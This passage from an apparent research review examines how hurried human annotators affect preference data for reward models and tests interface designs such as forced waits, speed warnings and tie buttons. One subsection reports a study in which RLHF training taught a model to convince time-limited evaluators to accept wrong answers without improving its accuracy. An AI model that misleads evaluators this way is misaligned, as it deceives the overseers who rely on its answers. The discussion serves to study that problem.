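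If a group contains only one comparison, the method is identical to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Developers can therefore mix data with and without times.

In simulations where some annotators worked several times faster than others, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry method with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how the simulation produced choices and times. The table shows how often each method predicted new choices correctly after training on 50 comparisons.

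| Simulated choices and times | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Bradley–Terry choices with noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The gain was smallest, at 1.4 points, in the drift-diffusion simulation, the most realistic of the three. Ranking all annotators' times together was worse than ignoring the times, because fast annotators then appeared to have strong preferences. The simulated annotators differed only in a factor that multiplied all of their times. They all had the same boundary, so none of them hurried by settling for less evidence.

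On the real dataset MultiPref, response times did not help even when Kaufmann and colleagues also grouped comparisons by text length. This may be because annotators also had to give extra ratings and written reasons, or because they were sometimes idle or changed pace during a session.

Ranking pairs by how many of the four annotators agreed worked much better as a signal of preference strength. It raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3.0 points. This signal is expensive because several people must judge each pair. If annotators share a shortcut, they will also agree most strongly where it applies, and the method would treat their shared bias as a strong preference.

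### Which words annotators read

A response time does not show whether an annotator read both answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured reading directly with a website that blurred all the text except the words under the cursor. Mouse movements showed what people read, in what order and for how long. The researchers paid 300 people on Prolific $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs from a public collection of chatbot answers. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs in the dataset, called PreferRead.

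Annotators had no deadline but still skipped text, especially near the end of an answer. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. This fits the idea that people stop reading once they have seen enough to decide. Stopping early can be a sensible way to save time when an answer is bad from the first line, but annotators would often miss a mistake at the end.

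Annotators reread the prompt or one of the answers in 54% of cases. They reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the rejected one in 25%. Most people who reread anything read their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm their decision. In 18% of cases, annotators went back and forth between the two answers.

de Langis and colleagues then compared annotators who agreed about a pair with those who did not:

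| | What annotators who agreed did | What annotators who disagreed did |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | More common | Less common |
| Going back and forth between answers | Less common | More common |
| Reading speed | 315 ms a word | 338 ms a word |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Slower reading was correlated with more disagreement, probably because close pairs take longer to judge and people disagree about them more often. As in the lottery experiment, this doesn't mean that reading slowly makes judgments worse. Rereading was correlated with more agreement, but the people who reread may have been more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that rereading improves judgments.

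The share of words read was almost the same in both groups, and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. Agreement is a weak test of quality, because two people who both skip the end of an answer will miss the same mistake there and may well agree. The pairs with planted mistakes proposed earlier would be a better test.

The method also changes how people read. At 315 to 338 milliseconds a word, annotators read fewer than 200 words a minute, and some complained that using the mouse slowed them down. At this speed, ten pairs of about 325 words take around 18 minutes, so the $3 fee comes to about $10 an hour before counting time spent on the tutorial. Participants who finished early earned more per hour but got no more pairs to judge. Annotators with a long queue of piece-rate work would have a stronger reason to skip text.

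Reading records can distinguish two kinds of quick judgment that response times cannot. One annotator may read both answers and decide at once, while another takes the same time but never reaches the second half and so misses part of the evidence.

### When a trained model misleads evaluators

Hurried annotators may be easier to fool, and training on their choices could reward a model for fooling them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard training with human feedback has this effect. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. Training made the model more convincing to these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming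 problems.

The experiment varied the model but not the time limit. All of the evaluators had limited time, so their errors could also come from difficult tasks or a lack of expertise, and they might have made the same mistakes with an hour for each answer. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to randomly assign evaluators to short and long limits and show both groups answers from the model before and after training. If time pressure is responsible, training should cause fewer extra errors under the longer limit. The evaluators also judged single answers as right or wrong. In preference annotation, seeing a second answer might expose a mistake, or it might leave less time to check either one.

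### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator who wants to save time can also give the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the share at about 30% when workers received no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

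Both estimates date from 2023, when chatbots were less capable and less common than in 2026. They also concern writing, which takes more effort than choosing between two answers and, unlike a click, leaves text that an employer can examine. We therefore cannot infer from these studies how often people use chatbots for preference annotation.

A piece rate gives annotators a strong incentive to use a chatbot. At $0.60 a comparison, an annotator who needs 30 seconds to paste a pair into a chatbot and copy its verdict would earn $72 an hour, compared with $9 for someone who spends four minutes judging each pair carefully. Gold questions would probably not stop this, because they are obvious pairs that a capable chatbot usually gets right. A minimum response time would probably not stop it either, since the annotator could wait before submitting.

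Chatbot use could also make a dataset look better than it is. If several annotators ask the same chatbot, they will agree with one another more often and answer more consistently than they would on their own. They will also share the chatbot's errors, so a majority vote will not remove those errors, and the reward model will learn the chatbot's preferences instead of the annotators'.

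## Tests of interfaces that slow people down or let them abstain

Companies can also discourage hurried answers by redesigning the annotation screen to block quick answers, warn people who go too fast, or include a button for pairs with no clear winner. Most tests of these designs used surveys, image tasks or search results, not pairs of chatbot answers.

### Waiting before answering

Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025), in *Pause before action*, tested short forced waits on 120 people in Japan. Each person saw 360 grids of black and white tiles and judged whether more than half of the tiles were black. One group could answer immediately. The other two saw the grid immediately but had to wait 1 or 2.5 seconds for the answer buttons to appear. Black tiles made up 45% or 55% of the difficult grids and 35% or 65% of the easy ones.

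| Wait | Accuracy, difficult grids | Accuracy, easy grids | Irritation, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 91.1% | Not asked |
| 1 second | 75.2% | 99.0% | 29 |
| 2.5 seconds | 77.5% | 99.3% | 42 |

Both waits improved accuracy, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Shirasuna and colleagues recommend the shorter wait because it gave most of the benefit with less irritation. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a small further gain from the longer wait.

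In the experiment, a 1-second wait raised choice sensitivity in the Bradley–Terry formula by about half on the difficult grids and doubled it on the easy ones. People who could answer immediately got about one easy grid in eleven wrong, compared with about one in a hundred for those who had to wait. The wait therefore seems to have prevented many careless clicks.

Shirasuna and colleagues also ran a simulation to explain why a short wait should be best. A simulated person starts with an estimate near 50% and makes 150 small adjustments, which on average move the estimate towards the true share of black tiles. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off. The researchers then subtract a penalty for thinking that grows steadily and reaches half the largest possible benefit by the last adjustment. The net benefit peaks after an average of 23 adjustments on difficult grids and 28 on easy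 ones. Without the penalty, it peaks at 95 and 100.

The early peak follows from the assumptions, because a drawback that keeps growing must eventually outweigh a benefit that has leveled off. The simulation can't show how large the drawback is or how many seconds people should wait. The researchers also point out that answers given after 2.5 seconds were less accurate than earlier ones. But people take longer on grids they find confusing, which also distorted the raw lottery data. Looking at easy and difficult grids separately doesn't fully solve this problem, because grids with the same share of black tiles may not be equally hard to judge.

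A 1-second wait would do almost nothing in preference annotation, where reading alone takes minutes. A useful lock would have to last about as long as reading does. Suppose a company pays $0.60 a comparison and locks the buttons for 2.4 minutes, the reading time for two 300-word answers. Nobody can then finish more than 25 comparisons or earn more than $15 in an hour. Without the lock, an annotator who skims each pair in 90 seconds earns $24 an hour, while a careful one who takes four minutes earns $9 with or without it. The lock therefore cuts the extra pay for skimming from $15 an hour to $6, and annotators can read during the wait without losing pay.

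A four-minute lock would remove the reward completely, but it would waste time on obvious pairs. Annotators could also open another task in a second browser tab while they wait, as some crowdworkers already do. The best evidence for a long lock on a reading task is still the relevance experiment in which American crowdworkers agreed more with trained assessors when they had to view each document for 30 seconds.

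### Text that appears at reading speed

Kapelner and Chandler (2010) tested two ways of slowing down survey respondents, hoping they would use the extra time to read. According to Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014), in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, they gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a survey in which the "continue" button stayed disabled for a while. In a second version, called Kapcha, the words also faded in at 250 words a minute. Both versions improved the quality of answers, Kapcha more so, but more people also dropped out, especially from Kapcha.

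Revilla and colleagues tested similar designs on a marketing panel in Mexico, with 200 to 250 people in each group. One design enforced a minimum time per page, another showed the question, the answer options and the "next" button one after another, and the third revealed the text character by character. The median time to finish the survey rose from about 22 minutes to between 33 and 39. Very few people in the ordinary version finished in less than the minimum of about 14 minutes, so the designs slowed down almost everyone, not only the people who rushed.

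Quality improved on some measures. The share of people who gave the same answer to every item in at least one list fell from 10–12% to 3–8%, though part of this drop may be mechanical, since some versions showed each row only after the person had answered the previous one. People also contradicted themselves less when the question and options appeared in stages. But complaints about speed rose from 5–8% of respondents to 29–41%. The dropout rate was clearly higher only in one version of the minimum-time design, at 47% compared with 30% in its control group.

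The new design broke one quality check, which told people to tick every box in a row of a large grid. In the versions that revealed the page gradually, the next column appeared as soon as people had ticked one box, so many moved on too early. Only 3–8% of people who saw these versions passed, compared with 24–30% of those who saw the ordinary page. An annotation company that reveals answers gradually would face a similar risk, because annotators may form a view of the first answer before the second appears, or find it harder to look back and forth.

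In half of the groups in Mexico, people first chose a comfortable reading speed, and 55% of them said that 250 words a minute was too fast. After Revilla and colleagues lowered the speed for anyone who failed a question about the text, 73% were at 200 words a minute or less. At that speed, reading two 300-word answers takes three minutes, compared with 2.4 minutes at 250 words a minute. The fading text was unfamiliar and may have seemed faster than it was, but many annotators probably need more reading time than the earlier calculations assumed.

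None of these measures compares close pairs with obvious ones. They detect people who barely read the questions, which is a different problem from deciding with too little evidence.

### Warnings after a fast answer

An interface can let people work at their own pace and warn them only when they go too fast. In *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) tested such a warning in six survey experiments with between 913 and 3,046 people each. Anyone who answered in less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question saw a message saying that they seemed to have responded very quickly and asking whether they wanted to reconsider.

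Without warnings, between 37% and 85% of people answered at least one of seven questions too fast. Among these people, warnings reduced the number of later questions they rushed by 10% to 24%. One warning worked about as well as a warning every time, and few people abandoned the survey.

Slowing down did not clearly improve the answers. Conrad and colleagues could check accuracy in one experiment because its seven questions were simple arithmetic and probability problems. Among people who received warnings, 22.6% got at least six right, compared with 22.0% of the others.

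| Education | At least six right, no warnings | At least six right, warnings |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 34.3% | 30.9% |

Only the gain in the middle group was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Conrad and colleagues argue that the questions were too hard for the first group and too easy for the third, so extra time could help only the second. The drift-diffusion model also predicts the largest gains at intermediate difficulty. But two-thirds of the graduates got fewer than six questions right, so the questions were not very easy for them. The gain may be due to chance, since there were three groups and no overall effect.

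A promise reduced rushing about as much as the warning did. Half of the people in the same experiment clicked a statement committing them to read and think carefully. They rushed 2.0 of the seven questions on average, compared with 2.4 for the others. Accuracy rose clearly only among graduates, from 26.8% to 38.8%. That result contradicts the idea that the questions were too easy for graduates to improve, and Conrad and colleagues suggest that a promise may motivate graduates in a way that a warning doesn't.

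An annotation company would need a lower time threshold than 350 milliseconds a word, which allows 3.5 minutes for two 300-word answers. The careful annotator in the earlier model takes 2.4 minutes to read them and 0.75 to decide on an obvious pair, a total of 3.15 minutes, and would get a warning for a correct answer. Conrad and colleagues cite 215 milliseconds a word as a typical reading speed for American college students. At that threshold, which allows 2.2 minutes, the careful annotator would get no warning, but the annotator who skims in 90 seconds still would.

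Annotators on a piece rate lose money when they slow down, whereas survey respondents lose a little time. A warning with no consequences may therefore affect annotators less, and one that threatens their pay would push them to wait before clicking, whether or not they were reading.

### A "no clear difference" button

A tie button lets annotators say that neither answer is clearly better. Employers might add one to save time on close pairs and remove guesses from the data. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) compared forced choices with choices that allowed a tie. Crowdworkers saw a search query and two web pages and chose the more relevant page. The study used 12 queries with 12 pages each, giving 66 pairs and 220 groups of three pages per query. The researchers collected at least three judgments of every pair and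 combined them by weighted majority vote.

Hui and Berberich first checked whether the combined choices were transitive. If people prefer page A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. If A ties with B and B with C, A should tie with C.

| | Share of groups of three that were transitive |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 96% |
| Tie allowed, all groups | 75% |
| Tie allowed, no ties in the group | 98% |
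| Tie allowed, one tie | 90% |
| Tie allowed, two or three ties | 32% |

Random choices are often transitive too, so these percentages should be compared with chance. Three forced choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are circular, so random clicking is transitive 75% of the time. With a tie button, 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are transitive, or 48%. Forced choices therefore achieved 84% of the possible improvement over chance, and choices with a tie button achieved 52%. The tie button still did worse, but part of the gap in the raw percentages arises because the extra option makes transitive outcomes less likely by chance.

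Intransitive ties don't necessarily mean that people judged badly. Suppose three answers have utilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and an annotator calls any difference below 0.5 a tie. The annotator ties the first answer with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the first to the third. These judgments fail the transitivity test even though the annotator follows a single ordering without error. High transitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy either, for the same reason that consistency doesn't.

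Hui and Berberich also compared the results with official grades from TREC, a long-running program for testing search engines. The table covers the pairs of pages that had different grades.

| | Forced choice | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the page with the higher grade | 81% | 62% |
| Chose the page with the lower grade | 19% | 7% |
| Called it a tie | – | 31% |

The tie button removed more than half of the wrong choices, and the remaining choices were right 90% of the time. But it also removed many correct choices. If people called ties on the same pairs they disagreed about under forced choice, their forced choices on those pairs were right a little over 60% of the time. People who press the tie button therefore often have a slight preference that is better than a guess.

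Hui and Berberich found that workers' agreement on whether a pair was a tie was close to chance, with a Fleiss κ of 0.07. The tie button did not save a significant amount of time either, because workers spent most of their time reading. They took 32 seconds per pair with the button and 34 without it.

Pairs with equal official grades are this study's closest equivalent to close pairs. Forced choices on them split almost evenly, and when a tie button was available, the combined vote was a tie on 60% of them. However, two pages with the same grade can still differ in quality, and judging relevance to a search is a narrower task than judging which chatbot answer is better.

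### What a reward model gains and loses from ties

Suppose an annotator forms a noisy impression that follows the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, and presses the tie button whenever the impression is weak. The cutoff is chosen so that the annotator calls 39% of truly equal pairs ties, which matches the share of ties among all the individual judgments that Hui and Berberich collected with a tie button. A developer can handle these ties in several ways, which give different results for a pair whose true utility difference is 0.5.

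| What the developer does with ties | Difference the reward model learns |
|---|---|
| Discards them and trains on the rest | 0.69 |
| Counts each as half a vote for each answer | 0.43 |
| Adds a tie cutoff to the formula and estimates it | 0.50 |

Discarding ties exaggerates the difference between two answers because the remaining choices come from strong impressions, which are more often right. The ranking of the answers stays correct, but a developer who mixes this data with forced choices would be combining two different scales. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer makes the difference look too small.

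On near-ties, each label in this model provides about 18% more information with a tie button, even if the developer discards the ties. A forced choice gives a faint preference the same weight as a strong one, and many of those faint preferences are wrong. The gain depends on annotators using a consistent cutoff for calling a tie, and the low agreement about ties suggests that they would not. A developer could estimate each annotator's cutoff, but only with enough labels from each one.

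If a tie pays the same as a choice, hurried annotators can also press the tie button without reading, which looks more honest than clicking at random. The *PATS* instruction to avoid "No preference" unless teachers could not decide reduces this risk, though it may also lead people to guess.

*Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages workers to answer only the questions they are sure of and skip the rest. For preference annotation, such a rule could multiply an annotator's bonus by 4/3 for each correct gold question, cancel it for a wrong answer, and leave it unchanged for a skip. Answering then raises the expected bonus only when the annotator is more than 75% sure. Doubling the bonus instead would never make skipping worthwhile, because even a guess between two answers is right half the time.

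*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) extends the idea to tasks where workers can mark every option they think may be correct. In a comparison of two answers, marking both would mean a tie. Both schemes rely on gold questions, which in preference annotation are pairs with an obvious winner. Annotators therefore lose no pay by skipping close pairs, but the buyer learns only that they found those pairs hard.

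### Second looks and written reasons

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, propose letting workers correct themselves. A worker answers a question, sees a reference answer such as another worker's, and can then change the first answer. The paper's evidence that this improves the data comes from numerical experiments.

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, tested self-correction on 196 Japanese crowdworkers, who earned about $1 each for the job. The workers had to match a photograph of a bird to one of four similar species. All of them could reconsider each answer, and half also saw the answer of someone who had scored in the top 20%.

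Accuracy did not improve when workers only reconsidered their own answers, but it rose clearly when they saw a strong worker's answer. Some of the gain could come from copying the better worker. But workers who had seen other people's answers also scored higher on a final test without help, so they probably learned something. The researchers excluded people who scored very low on the later tests and did not report results separately for hard and easy photographs.

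The result is hard to apply to preference annotation. Kobayashi and colleagues could identify strong workers because the photographs had right answers. On a question of tone, an annotator who sees someone else's choice might simply conform. Conformity would also remove the benefit of collecting several votes. In the earlier model, a majority of five hurried annotators is right 81% of the time, but only 68% if four of them copy the first. A company that used second looks should therefore combine the answers annotators gave before the second look.

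Shah and Zhou's design makes workers take a second look at every question. *Millionaire* (2018) describes a cheaper version in which workers see a hint only for questions they are unsure about. In preference annotation, a hint could be a fact-check or a note about a claim near the end of an answer. Such hints would give annotators new evidence without telling them which answer someone else preferred.

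Asking annotators to write a reason is another way to make them reconsider, and it gives the employer something to check on close pairs, where gold questions don't work. Labelers in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project had to write before choosing, but the project changed too many other things at once to show whether the writing helped. Kobayashi and colleagues mention two systems, Revolt and MicroTalk, in which workers can change their answers after reading other people's justifications.

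Writing reasons takes time, so annotators on a piece rate would earn less per hour. If a short reason takes 30 seconds, the careful annotator who earns $9 an hour at $0.60 a comparison would earn $8 an hour. Annotators could also ask a chatbot to write the reason, as many crowdworkers apparently did when they had to write summaries in 2023.

### Spending more time on close pairs

A company could put extra effort into only the pairs that seem close, rather than slowing down every comparison. It could ask the same annotator to think longer, collect more votes or send the pair to an expert. The table uses the earlier drift-diffusion model, with a reading time of 2.4 minutes for each person. It starts from one careful annotator with a boundary of 1.5.

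| Utility difference | One careful annotator | Same annotator, boundary doubled | Majority of three careful annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% in 4.6 minutes | 65% in 11.1 minutes | 61% in 13.9 minutes |
| 0.5 | 82% in 4.3 minutes | 95% in 7.8 minutes | 91% in 12.9 minutes |
| 2 | 99.8% in 3.1 minutes | Nearly 100% in 3.9 minutes | Nearly 100% in 9.4 minutes |

In this model, giving one annotator more time is cheaper than adding annotators because only one person has to read the answers. However, the model assumes that an annotator can keep finding new evidence at the same rate, so it probably overestimates the advantage of extra time. Two chatbot answers contain limited evidence, and someone who misunderstood a technical claim may misunderstand it again on rereading, while a second annotator might not.

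The table also supports the argument that extra time does little good on near-ties. Doubling the boundary improves accuracy by 7 points at a difference of 0.1 and by 13.5 points at 0.5, where it also adds less time. A wrong choice matters less when the answers are almost equal, so each extra minute prevents about 17 times as much lost utility at a difference of 0.5 as at 0.1. Unless a company has to rank two nearly equal chatbots, it should spend extra time on pairs of intermediate difficulty rather than on the closest ones.

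Companies that buy extra votes can save money by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree, which always gives the same majority as asking three people. In the model, a third annotator is needed for 49% of pairs at a difference of 0.1, 30% at 0.5 and 0.5% at 2. The extra votes still go mostly to the closest pairs, where they are worth least. The method also misses errors that annotators share, because nobody checks a pair on which the first two agree.

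An expert could be more efficient when the difference between answers depends on knowledge. Suppose an expert turns such differences into evidence twice as fast as the careful annotator. At a utility difference of 0.5, the expert reaches 95% accuracy in 3.8 minutes including reading, about half the time the careful annotator needs. The expert is then worth up to about twice the careful annotator's hourly wage. On questions of taste, the expert may have no such advantage.

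All of these methods depend on finding the right pairs. A tie button could flag pairs for a second opinion, and Hui and Berberich's data suggest this would often be useful, since about 58% of the pairs that workers called ties had different official grades. But workers agreed so little about which pairs were ties that the choice of pairs would depend partly on who judged them. A reward model could instead select pairs whose answers it scores similarly, although it would miss close pairs where its bias makes it score one answer much higher.

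### The designs compared

| Design | How it could help | Cost in time | Evidence | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the answer buttons | Removes the reward for answering early | Idle time on quick decisions | Accuracy on difficult grids rose from 67% to 75% with a 1-second wait (Shirasuna and colleagues) | Elsewhere: image judgments |
| Reveal text gradually | Encourages people to read in order | 11 to 17 minutes on a 22-minute survey | Less repetitive answering, more complaints (Revilla and colleagues) | Elsewhere: surveys |
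| Warn fast workers | Makes people feel that someone is watching | Little, except for people who rush | 10–24% less rushing, no overall gain in accuracy (Conrad and colleagues) | Elsewhere: surveys |
| Ask for a promise to be careful | Appeals to conscientiousness | A few seconds, once | Less rushing, better accuracy among graduates (Conrad and colleagues) | Elsewhere: surveys |
| Add a tie button | Removes guesses and identifies possible close pairs | No clear change | Fewer wrong choices, but 31% of real differences called ties (Hui and Berberich) | Closely related: pairs of web pages |
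| Show another worker's answer | Prompts people to correct mistakes | A second look at each item | Accuracy rose only when workers saw a strong worker's answer (Kobayashi and colleagues) | Elsewhere: bird photographs |
| Ask for written reasons | Makes careless choices easier to spot | About 30 seconds a pair, assumed | Higher agreement in a project that changed several things at once | Preference annotation, but not a separate test |
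| Add a third annotator after a disagreement | Concentrates votes on disputed pairs | One extra reading on disputed pairs | Accuracy rises from 82% to 91% at a difference of 0.5 | Model calculation |
| Give harder pairs more time or an expert | Collects more or better evidence | 3.5 extra minutes, or a higher wage | Accuracy rises from 82% to 95% at a difference of 0.5 | Model calculation |
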